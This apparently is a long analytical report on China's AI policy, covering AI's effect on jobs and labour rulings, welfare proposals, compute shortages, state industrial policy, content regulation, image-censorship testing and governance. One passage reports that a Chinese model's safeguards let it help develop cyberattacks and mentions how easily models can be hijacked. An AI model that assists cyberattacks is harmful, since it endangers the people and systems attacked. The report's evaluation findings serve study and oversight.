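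The public's anxiety became a concern in itself. Tencent's research institute surveyed more than 3,000 internet users in September 2025, and nearly 80 percent feared that AI would reduce the value of their professional skills. The official *Science and Technology Daily* has told platforms to stop promoting the idea that anyone who doesn't use AI will fall behind, even though a national campaign is trying to get everybody to use it.

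### From one sentence to eighteen tasks

Some early proposals were more generous than anything the government has adopted. At the legislature's annual session in March 2025, an official suggested a package of tax incentives, retraining, wage subsidies and possible limits on automation in certain jobs. Liu Qingfeng, the founder of iFlytek, which built Shanghai's criminal-case system, proposed special unemployment insurance for people displaced by AI.

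The AI Plus policy of August 2025 was much more modest. In the policy's one sentence on the risk to jobs, the State Council told officials to strengthen job-risk assessments for AI applications, steer innovation towards uses that create jobs, and reduce the impact on employment.

Sheehan expected nothing to come of the assessments, but a couple of months later a standards committee finished a national standard with guidance on how to carry them out for generative AI. The guidance is general and voluntary, but Chinese regulation often starts this way. The rule that companies must label AI-generated content first appeared in autumn 2021, when nobody really enforced it, and became precise and enforceable only in autumn 2025. If job assessments took as long, companies would face firm requirements in about 2029.

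In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on AI and jobs. The 15th Five-Year Plan, in March, required officials to deal with the effects of AI and other new technologies on employment, but did not specify how. In June the State Council issued a five-year employment plan. Lexis China's *State Council Issues the Plan for Implementing the Employment-first Strategy* lists the plan's nine tasks, which include early warning of job losses and more support for graduates, migrant workers and people in flexible jobs.

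The labour ministry followed with a wage plan in July. *China targets wage reform to shield labour market from AI disruptions* (Alice Li, 2026) reports that the ministry wants more collective wage bargaining in private companies, higher pay for frontline workers and restraint on "excessively high earnings" in state firms. The ministry also wants to improve how minimum wages are set and begin research towards a minimum wage law.

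Higher wages would spread the gains from AI to people who still have jobs, but they wouldn't help people who have lost theirs, and they would give employers another reason to automate. Collective bargaining also requires someone who can bargain for workers. China's roughly 300 million union members all belong to a federation that the Party controls. Eli Friedman, a sociologist who studies the federation, says its officials aren't allowed to confront management or lead strikes. When workers in Shenzhen tried to form their own union in 2018, the government jailed people.

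### What the October 2026 guidelines require

The promised document, the State Council General Office's *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026), appeared on 23 October 2026. It sets out 18 tasks in six areas: creating jobs with AI, adopting it in ways that protect jobs, training, employment services, workers' rights and social insurance, and monitoring. These are instructions to officials, so a worker can't sue an employer for ignoring them.

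The table covers the tasks that matter most to someone who loses a job.

| Task | Who has to do what | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Slow displacement | Officials should promote AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and be cautious in labour-intensive industries. Companies are only encouraged to warn staff early and help them move. | None named |
| Assess job risks | Reviewers must assess AI projects that need market access and could cause large job losses. For other projects it depends on circumstances. | None named |
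| Help displaced workers | Labour bureaus should offer advice, training and job referrals, and pay unemployment insurance in full and on time. | Existing insurance fund |
| Create jobs | Officials should help AI companies grow and hire. | Existing loan scheme and state investment funds |
| Extend social insurance | Officials should encourage flexible workers to join the employees' pension scheme and expand injury cover for gig workers. | Mainly contributions |
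| Prepare for mass layoffs | Governments should add AI to their plans for large-scale unemployment. | None named |

The risk assessments come closest to a binding rule. They would probably apply to services such as robotaxis, which need official permission to operate. But the State Council hasn't said which industries are covered or how many jobs must be at risk, so reviewers can decide for themselves whether a project needs an assessment. It also hasn't required them to reject projects that fail.

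Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang, shows how such a review can work. By November 2025 it had assessed 13 major projects under an earlier policy that wasn't specific to AI. The developer assesses the project first, then the labour bureau does, and outside experts may check the result. The county postponed one project, a platform for managing electricity supply, partly because it would have created too few local jobs. A review can therefore delay a project, but a county is likely to focus on local jobs, so it would presumably favour a project that created jobs in Tiantai even if it eliminated more in Shanghai.

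The guidelines contain no budget figure. The loans and investment funds go to companies, which may not hire the people who need work. Displaced workers get the existing statutory unemployment insurance, but only if they paid in for at least a year, lost their job involuntarily and are registered as looking for work. Graduates who have never been hired haven't paid in, so the insurance doesn't cover those left unemployed by a recruitment freeze.

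Training is the other main form of help. The government aims to subsidise more than 10 million training places in 2026, according to Huanqiu's *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026). Shanghai offers a 40-hour course for "AI promoters". In Shenzhen, a company seeking official backing to lead a training network has to bring in at least five other companies and show that the network can supply 300 jobs. Shenzhen's approach seems better, because it starts with employers who have vacancies. Sheehan points out that a *People's Daily* commentary in March described education as a safety net for workers, though none of the measures it listed would redistribute money.

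The State Council also wants companies to try out an "unemployment buffer period", but doesn't say how long it should last or what workers should earn during it. Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, had already gone a little further in September, with plans to explore both buffer periods and a minimum share of human work in labour-intensive industries. It has set no figure for that share. A minimum would directly limit automation, but it would be hard to enforce because officials would have to define what counts as human work on a line where people and robots hand parts to each other.

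The monitoring tasks suit the party-state much better. Jiangsu wants to use companies' electricity consumption and wage payments as early signs of trouble. The State Council wants government bodies to share industry and job data. It also wants employment offices to use software that works out which benefits or courses suit a person and sends that person the details. This could reach the many people who don't claim help they are entitled to. The authorities could also use the same data to identify which factories are likely to have protests soon, and one of the tasks is to coordinate the response to labour disputes involving AI.

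The labour and planning authorities will coordinate all this. This is a change from the January 2026 plan for AI in factories, which the labour ministry didn't sign.

### Can a company dismiss someone because of AI?

Chinese employers need a legal reason to dismiss someone. Under Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law, one reason is that the objective circumstances behind the contract have changed so much that it can no longer be carried out. The employer must first try to agree on new terms. If that fails, it can dismiss the worker with 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay. Two cases have tested whether AI counts as such a change.

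The first case went to labour arbitration in Beijing, which workers and employers normally have to try before going to court. A company had replaced an employee named Liu with an automated system, and the arbitrator ruled the dismissal unlawful. Beijing's labour bureau publicised the case in December 2025. Scanlon mistakenly calls the decision a court ruling.

Xinhua later explained the reasoning in a commentary that Sheehan translates. A change in objective circumstances must be something the parties couldn't foresee or control, such as a natural disaster. Adopting AI is a business decision, and if a company then dismisses the person whose job the software does, it passes the ordinary risks of new technology on to them. According to Scanlon, the company should first have tried to renegotiate the contract, retrain Liu or find another post.

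The second case did reach the courts, in Hangzhou, where a ruling in April 2026 also went against the employer. The fullest account is a reader's comment on ChinaTalk, so the details are less certain than the outcome. A 35-year-old supervisor checked the quality of an AI model's answers for 25,000 yuan a month. His employer said AI could now do his job, cut his pay to 15,000 yuan, and dismissed him when he refused to accept the cut. A district court and then the city's intermediate court found the dismissal illegal, and he received more than 260,000 yuan. Both courts accepted that companies may adopt AI but rejected the claim that doing so makes an employment contract impossible to carry out.

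The AI boom had created his job. The State Council's guidelines list AI trainers among the new occupations that should absorb displaced workers, but correcting a model becomes less necessary as the model improves.

The authorities have designated both decisions "representative cases". According to ChinaTalk, officials choose such cases to show courts, companies and the public what they want, and can just as easily give a case no publicity. Scanlon's comparison to binding precedent in American law is therefore too strong. Judges will probably rule the same way while the leadership cares about jobs, but may stop if its priorities change.

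The rulings also make dismissal more expensive without preventing it. The Hangzhou payment equals about ten months of the supervisor's old salary, so a company that can do without him recovers the money in less than a year. Article 41 of the same law allows larger layoffs after a major technological change, if the company has first tried to amend contracts, consulted its staff and reported to the labour bureau. Neither case decided how that article applies to AI. Employers can also legally cut jobs by not replacing people who leave.

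Even so, the rulings are currently the strongest protection Chinese workers have against AI. Employers know they may have to pay, and workers can use this to negotiate a transfer or a better settlement. Sheehan thinks the authorities want to slow the change down and gain time. The rulings only help workers who already have proper contracts. If higher dismissal costs make employers more reluctant to hire, young people will find it harder to get work.

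### Cai Fang's case for unconditional support

The labour economist Cai Fang wants the state to support people whether or not they have work. *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026) translates an article he published in June on the front page of *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School.

Cai argues that AI already performs many office tasks about as well as an average worker. It first displaces people with weaker skills, especially young people with entry-level skills and older workers who haven't kept up with technology. He expects it to move up to the most expert work and, once combined with robots, to take over much manual work. Each advance devalues skills that people spent years acquiring. Retraining helps, but workers may have to retrain repeatedly, and some will always be between jobs. He also warns that the effects may build up unnoticed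 and then become obvious suddenly, leaving no time to design a benefits system.

He therefore proposes three changes:

- The minimum living allowance should become easier to get and cover more people, borrowing from the idea of a universal basic income.
- Minimum wages should rise towards living wages, meaning enough to live on decently.
- The residents' pension should become a basic pension that every older person receives equally, without having paid contributions.

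An unconditional pension can help working-age people threatened by AI. Contributory pensions depend on steady employment, so someone who loses a job at 50 may never build up a decent one. Working people also often support their parents, so a better pension for a retired farmer leaves more money with her daughter in the city. A pension that matches the rural living allowance is affordable, costing about half a percent of GDP.

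The objection is that it does little for a 28-year-old who needs to pay rent now. The broader living allowance would help that person more, but it is also closer to what Xi has condemned as "welfarism". In February, according to Scanlon, Cai went further. He suggested that AI would increasingly replace all human jobs, and proposed exploring a basic income and subsidising work such as the performing arts and physical bookshops. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that by the 2026 Bund Summit, a conference in Shanghai, he was calling the effect on employment highly uncertain. He still advised the government to prepare before the damage is visible, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on his February forecast being right.

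The October guidelines suggest that officials aren't rethinking employment policy from the ground up, although Scanlon takes the appearance of such ideas in mainstream debate as a sign that they are. The State Council encourages flexible workers to join the employees' pension scheme, which means paying contributions out of unsteady incomes, whereas Cai wants a pension that doesn't depend on contributions. The task on income distribution deals largely with how to pay highly skilled people. The guidelines also include one sentence on using the gains from AI to improve people's livelihoods, but they don't specify how.

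The government could tax those gains. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said in 2025 that he would support giving the state a share of what robots produce. Opponents say such a tax would take money from the companies leading China's technological competition with other countries. The government hasn't adopted one.

### Does protecting jobs slow the spread of AI?

Scanlon argues that the Party may hold AI back where job losses become visible, because it depends on rising living standards and fears collective action. China may therefore be less capable of disruptive adoption than many people in Washington assume. Besides the Wuhan freeze, she cites an industry representative who told her that Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of couriers. The claim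 is plausible, but it rests on a single unnamed source.

The October guidelines, published after her essay, further support her argument. In them, the State Council, which also set the AI Plus targets, tells officials to watch the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries. Wei Qijia, a researcher at an institute under the planning commission, has also suggested restricting job displacement that brings no benefit to society.

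But China has continued to push AI adoption. By the end of 2025, more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). In July 2026, Chongqing added to its adoption target a goal of growing its core AI industry to more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. On 21 October, two days before the jobs guidelines came out, the Party and State Council general offices called for AI Plus to be carried out in full, according to a National Business Daily headline. The guidelines also treat AI Plus as a source of jobs.

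None of this directly refutes Scanlon. Targets show what officials want, and a factory can use AI to inspect parts without dismissing anyone. Adoption could also be growing quickly but still more slowly than it would without the concern for jobs. No one has a good estimate of that difference.

Officials will most likely delay automation in some occupations and do very little to slow it elsewhere. Taxi drivers and couriers are numerous, work in public and can block a street together, so officials have a reason to slow the machines that would replace them. Translators and junior programmers are scattered across thousands of offices, and many of those who lose out will be people who were never hired. Their work is also what today's AI does best. Officials would then mainly slow driverless vehicles and perhaps some factory robots, while AI spread mostly freely through offices.

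Competition will also matter, because a manufacturer with hundreds of foreign rivals can't easily keep paying people whose work a machine does. Sheehan suggests that China's dominance of many supply chains might give its companies more room to do so than they had 25 years ago. That could be true of some exporters, but it seems less likely for companies whose fiercest competitors are other Chinese companies.

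State employers face less of this pressure. Some experts estimate that around 50 million people in China are on a government-funded payroll of some kind, and companies with at least some state ownership produce 30 to 40 percent of GDP. Civil servants and teachers with a place in the official headcount system, known as *bianzhi*, have almost complete job security. A former organiser for the Communist Youth League told ChinaTalk that by late 2025 the organisation was using DeepSeek to draft over four-fifths of its speeches and meeting summaries. A private company might have cut a job after automating that much of the work.

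ChinaTalk thinks these jobs involve more than paperwork. Local officials spend much of their day dealing with residents and other agencies, and many records are still kept on paper for security reasons, so AI can't read them. State bodies also employ people for political reasons, so they have less incentive to save on wages than a private owner would.

The state can spread the shock over many years by keeping staff it doesn't need, and it already employs enough people to do this. But this is an expensive form of welfare for people who were already fairly secure, and local governments are short of money. Many public bodies have already cut hiring and outsourced more work. Officials who use chatbots to write speeches keep their posts until they retire, while graduates who would once have been hired as their assistants have to look elsewhere.

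## What does the state add to China's AI effort, and what does it cost?

Private companies build China's best AI models. The state supplies electricity, money and customers, and has long worked to get advanced chips made in China. Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly three to seven months, and a shortage of computing power probably explains more of that gap than political control does. Political control changes the models' answers about China, but there is little evidence that it makes them worse at mathematics or programming.

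### How far behind are Chinese models?

Leading Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run them. Most leading American developers keep theirs private. The gap between the best open-weight and closed models is therefore a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released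 the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

By the same method, DeepSeek-R1, the model that made Chinese leaders confident in early 2025, was 130 days behind when it came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so China is ahead among models that anyone can download.

Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average at four months for the first part of 2026. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had earlier put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months using slightly older Chinese models,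 down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't mean China slipped back.

A lag of a few months can leave a big gap when models improve this quickly. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. If progress was steady, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 36 percentage points. American companies may also have stronger models they haven't released, as Raschka notes, and so may Chinese companies.

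For many buyers, the price matters more than the gap. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on another index, against 58 for Opus. A company that wants software to answer customers' emails may not notice the three-point difference.

China also does well on AI use. Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, quotes an article in which the state security minister, Chen Yixin, says more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. That is over a third of the population. Models in China were processing more than 140 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, every day. This is about 280,000 per user, far more than anyone types or reads, so most of them probably come from company software and automated agents.

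### Computing power is the main weakness

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, the American world leader.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip (million billion calculations a second) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Total computing power, in equivalents of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip | 880,000 | 23 million |

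Memory is the tightest limit on China's AI chip production. To get data fast enough, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers next to the processor. China makes little of it, and Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Chinese factories also have trouble making the processors. The United States and its allies don't let China buy the Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines, which print the finest circuits. So SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which spoils more chips and makes each good one more expensive.

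Chinese companies have much more computing power than Huawei can supply, because they also buy and smuggle Nvidia chips and rent them in other countries. Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, find that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group, compares all the computing power in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including abroad. It projects how many times larger the American total will be under two American policies.

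| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent computing from American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls on chips, smuggling and renting | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

American policy matters most if China's chip programme disappoints. In that case, strict controls more than triple the 2030 gap, from 5 times to 17 times. If the programme succeeds, the gap is between 3 and 5 times whichever policy the US chooses. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between success and disappointment.

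American companies have far more money as well. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to invest $53 billion over three years. The Chinese government's new $138 billion venture capital fund, which also covers other technologies, equals about a fifth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

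Because of the shortage, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions in July 2026, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, when demand overwhelmed its computers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that limited computing power is one reason to give a model away. Once the weights are public, other organisations can run the model on their own machines, so it spreads much further than Moonshot's hardware would allow.

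### What the state contributes

China's electricity supply is a clear advantage. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 rich democracies and their partners at each level of the AI industry. It ranks China ahead in energy and dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, such as phones and cars. It ranks the G7 group dominant in chips, cloud computing and software applications, and the two sides level on AI models.

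Electricity can partly make up for weak chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, while a comparable Nvidia system links 72. Huawei's system uses more power for the same work, which is easier to accept where power is cheap. The planning commission has been moving data centres to western China for this reason, according to MERICS's *China's AI development model*.

The state also wants to pool the country's computing power through a national network, launched in 2022, that is supposed to work much like an electricity grid. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives the network's target as more than 300 exaflops by 2025, with 60 percent of that in designated hubs. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) The latest five-year plan continues the project. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant who contributed to DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, sees it as a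 response to American export controls, because if China can't buy enough good chips, it has to make full use of the ones it has.

The main study of how well this support works is *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, by Chan, Smith and colleagues, published in 2025 for the research organisation RAND. They expect state support for research, training, computing and applications to speed up China's progress, but they attribute most of the recent growth to innovation by private companies. They also find some of the support wasteful. Local governments have rushed to build data centres, and the government allocates AI chips inefficiently, so some scarce chips don't go to those who could do most with them.

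Local investment funds have similar strengths and weaknesses. From 2013 to 2018, governments in China created an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year, according to Singer and Sheehan. These funds reached inland regions that private investors ignored. After the national AI plan of 2017 redirected much of this money towards AI, and private investors joined in, China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 percent to 48 percent in one year, compared with 38 percent for the United States. But the breakthrough product five years later, ChatGPT, was American. Much of China's effort had gone into uses such as face and voice recognition.

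Public bodies are also early customers. Police contracts helped facial-recognition companies develop more software, and local governments quickly adopted DeepSeek's models. Government contracts probably matter less to today's leading developers, which can sell to hundreds of millions of people and to companies abroad.

### The price of making chips at home

The state's most ambitious contribution is its chip programme, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang leads both the Party's science commission and the group that approves chip mergers and research funding. CSIS thinks this dual role lets Beijing act on technical breakthroughs faster than a committee of rival agencies could.

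The programme has had some success. Chinese chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent of the market. SMIC, its rival Hua Hong and a network of factories linked to Huawei want to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the discs on which factories print chips) to 100,000 within a year or two. A laboratory in Shenzhen has also built a prototype of the kind of machine that ASML can't sell to China, though Chan thinks commercial use is likely years away.

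American export controls created much of this market. Singer and Sheehan judge that the controls of October 2022 had only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. Chan thinks the controls have since slowed Chinese developers, but also made chip self-sufficiency a national priority and pushed developers to work with Chinese chipmakers. The controls may therefore limit China's computing power for several years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry.

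The drive for self-sufficiency can also delay Chinese developers' access to chips. By early March 2026 Nvidia had made about 250,000 of its H200 chips for Chinese customers, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports, according to IFP, an American research institute. Chinese companies wanted the chips, and their own government, rather than Washington, was holding them up. An H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100, so those chips together had more than a quarter of the computing power that Huawei will produce in all of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive said later in March that production would restart, so the delay may have been short.

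Chan, Smith and colleagues describe the choice facing a developer with too few chips. It can focus on building the best model possible now, or on making its software work on Chinese chips in case American supplies stop. Moonshot's investors would presumably prefer the first, while a government worried about sanctions has reason to prefer the second.

### What came from companies

Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces drive China's rise in AI as much as the state does. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely. In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices within days. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its latest model by 75 percent. Companies also poach each other's researchers, sometimes for millions.

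Lin counts more than thirty provincial governments that support their own AI companies against those of their neighbours. Anhui's development plan gives regional competition as the reason for its investments and doesn't mention national security. This competition is wasteful, since each province doesn't need its own leading AI company. But a good team rejected in one province can try another, and no single official can back the wrong technology for the whole country. Price wars make AI cheap for small factories but leave developers with less money for chips and research.

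The chip shortage has also made Chinese developers good at saving computing power. Many use a "mixture of experts", a design that passes each token through only a small part of the model, which makes a very large model much cheaper to run. DeepSeek has found ways to make a model look back at only the most relevant parts of a long document. Moonshot stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. American companies also use such methods, but Chan considers them more central to Chinese research because Chinese developers need them more. *Kimi K3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI using "far, far fewer resources".

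Some of the progress comes from copying. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs much less than discovering how to produce such answers. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, run through networks of accounts to hide who was behind them.

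It is hard to tell how much China's position depends on distillation. A gap of a few months is consistent with Chinese developers copying each new American model, but also with their doing good research with fewer chips. Chan argues that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise the methods in Chinese papers as real innovations. The savings on computing support his argument, because a model's answers don't reveal how to design it. Distillation probably shortens the gap, but it isn't a good way to take the lead because it needs a stronger model to copy.

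The main reason Chinese models are popular is that they are free to download. They have overtaken American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects that the most powerful Chinese models will no longer be free to download.

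### Is Beijing racing for human-level AI?

In Chan's view, Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology to spread through factories, hospitals and government offices, and are competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and robots. He told Congress that they are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. He accepts that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building AGI.

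The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation, argues that AGI is a critical goal of state planning and has been part of the Party's idea of frontier AI from the start. It cites the 2017 national AI plan, which lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" as part of new-generation AI. This is fairly weak evidence, because the Chinese word for "general", *tongyong*, can also mean "general-purpose", and a research topic in a long plan isn't necessarily a priority.

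Central control of chip funding and computing is better evidence for Jamestown's view, because a government that wanted to win a race to AGI would gather its scarce chips in one place. The AI Plus plan's call for stronger basic models and very large computing clusters is better evidence too. But better chips and models would also help a government that only wanted AI in every factory.

The government's other choices fit Chan's view better. It has set numerical targets for adoption but not for AGI, it has let provinces spread money and chips over many rival companies, and it has delayed imports of the chips that would help most at the frontier. A government that expected AGI within two or three years and thought the winner would gain a decisive advantage would be unlikely to make these choices.

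Even so, behaviour is an imperfect guide to what the leaders want. Chan himself attributes China's focus partly to its lack of chips and capital. A country with a sixth or a seventh of its rival's computing power would probably emphasise adoption whatever its leaders wanted. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that China is showing it can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time. This middle position seems closest to the evidence, although when the two have conflicted, Beijing has usually put self-sufficiency and adoption ahead of speed at the frontier.

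The Chinese state's priorities could change quickly. American debate now centres on whether AI will soon be able to build its own successors without human help, and whether the first country to reach that point would gain a lasting lead. If China's leaders came to believe that it would, they would have a strong reason to move chips from provincial projects to one or two developers.

### What the rules require

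Chinese regulators define AI safety largely in political terms. A public AI service must reflect "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or harms the country's image. Companies have to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. The internet regulator created the register in 2022 for algorithms that recommend videos and news, then adapted it for chatbots.

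A national standard from 2025 turns these principles into numbers. Ryan and colleagues set out what a developer has to do:

- Leave out any source of training data if more than 5 percent of it is "illegal or undesirable information".
- Check at least 4,000 items from each set of training data by hand, of which at least 96 percent must pass.
- Keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 types of risk, then put 1,000 random questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent.

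A developer can meet these numbers, because up to 160 of the 4,000 items and 100 of the 1,000 answers can fail. The standard is strict, but much easier to work with than the regulator's April 2023 draft, which was impossible to meet.

The 5 percent rule is cruder, because it applies to whole sources. If 6 percent of the posts on a discussion forum are unacceptable, the developer loses the other 94 percent too, even posts about cooking or car repairs. Officially approved text can replace some of what is lost. Cowhig describes one such collection, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, as a way to keep training data ideologically pure and make AI work better in Chinese. Free, approved text may be more of a subsidy than a burden for a small developer.

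### How models handle sensitive pictures

Earlier research on censorship by Chinese models dealt mostly with text. But people often use pictures to avoid text filters, and the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in November 2022 had no words to filter. Ryan and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) therefore tested how language models respond to 200 images likely to trigger censorship.

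They measured how often a model responded, which keywords it used, which language it answered in, and how much its answers differed in meaning from others. For the last measure, called semantic distance, software turns each answer into a list of numbers and calculates how far apart the lists are.

Counting refusals alone would miss answers that leave out important facts. A model shown the photograph of a man blocking tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 could refuse to answer, but it could also describe a pedestrian and some military vehicles without mentioning the protests. That description would count as a response and contain nothing false, but a student who didn't know the picture would not learn about the protests from it. Keywords and semantic distance can detect this kind of omission.

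Ryan and colleagues found censorship of images at several layers of the system. The layer affects whether people who download a model encounter the censorship. A company that runs a chatbot can add a filter that blocks certain questions or answers, but someone who runs the model on their own computer avoids that filter. If the developer has trained the model itself to avoid a subject, the downloaded copy avoids it too.

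The experiment is good evidence that censorship now extends to pictures. It doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter censorship, because the researchers picked images likely to trigger it. It also doesn't test whether a censored model is worse at other tasks.

### Do the rules make Chinese models less capable?

The available evidence is indirect because the ideal test, training the same large model once under the rules and once without them, would be very expensive.

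Chinese models' results suggest that censorship does little, if any, damage to their general reasoning ability. Their developers comply with the rules and have a fraction of the computing power of their American rivals, yet are only a few months behind. But the standard tests concentrate on subjects such as mathematics and programming, where political rules matter least. A model that avoids Chinese politics may be much worse at helping a historian, a journalist or an official who wants to know why a policy failed, with little effect on its test scores.

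The rules can also delay a company that has to pass an assessment before it launches a chatbot, and the delay affects a start-up more than it affects Alibaba. Regulators have eased the rules when they thought China was falling behind, most clearly in July 2023. Some requirements were never very effective, such as one that recommendation algorithms should "actively transmit positive energy", which was too vague to enforce.

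The 2020–2022 campaign against technology companies may have done more harm than the rules on content. Besides stopping Ant Group's listing, the authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. State bodies also took board seats at some companies. Singer and Sheehan find that many in the Party thought China had largely caught up in AI and could withstand the campaign, a belief that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed to be wrong.

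The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused China to fall behind. Most of the penalties were for conduct in payments, shopping and transport, and Chinese companies were strongest in image recognition, which did little to prepare them for chatbots. Alibaba also recovered well enough for its Qwen models to overtake Meta's Llama in popularity. The harm to new companies is harder to trace, because nobody records the founders who decided not to start one or the investors who put their money elsewhere.

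The state's political demands seem to have held back China's frontier AI less than the lack of chips has. If Singer and Sheehan are right about the cycle, the main risk is that success will lead the Party to tighten its demands again.

### Are open societies at a disadvantage?

In "Why China Will Rule AI", published in September 2026, Noema Magazine editor Nathan Gardels argues that China will rule AI more by governing the technology than by building the best models. In open societies, he writes, scientists and even the Pope give warnings, but companies and politicians disagree and no institution has the authority to impose control. He argues that the Party has that authority in China and will "resolutely thwart" any machine that threatens its dominance.

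His description of the United States is partly right. A 2023 order from President Biden required developers of advanced AI to report their safety tests, and President Trump's administration revoked it in 2025. But democracies can impose binding rules on AI, as the European Union has done. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres, though it is easier to restrict foreign customers than powerful companies at home. Voters can also change what politicians do, and the Democrats won that month's congressional elections amid a growing backlash against AI data centres.

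Gardels is also right that the Party can act quickly against a company, as it did with Ant Group. But his description of firm Party control fits the AI industry less well. Lin counts 5,100 AI companies in China, many supported by provinces whose aims conflict with Beijing's. Ministries also sometimes disagree on the rules.

The premise that ideological control amounts to control of dangerous AI is the weakest, because a model can satisfy the censors and still help a hacker. Chinese tests mainly check a model's answers to questions, which reveal little about what an AI agent would do with network access. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the safeguards in Z.ai's GLM-5.2 allow it to help develop cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. GLM-5.2 did seem harder to hijack than other Chinese models.

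The Party would surely act against a machine it recognised as a rival, but China's leaders may not be looking for the danger Gardels has in mind. The threats he quotes from Chen Yixin's article come from people who use AI to spread rumours, attack computers or spy. Gardels himself notes that official propaganda dismisses Western warnings about losing control of AI as "fear-mongering".

If the leadership decided to stop a dangerous project, it could probably do so faster than Washington could, at least inside China. But it cannot recall models whose weights Chinese companies have already published. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and neither the company nor the Party can delete the copies downloaded abroad.

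## Could AI make the Party less dependent on its citizens?

Rulers share income partly because they fear revolt, partly because they need workers and taxpayers, and partly because they need people to carry out their orders. AI could weaken all three reasons. The evidence from China is mostly about fear of revolt, and suggests that local governments with better surveillance detain more activists and spend less on welfare than they otherwise would. The Party will still need citizens to work and police to obey orders until machines can replace most of them.

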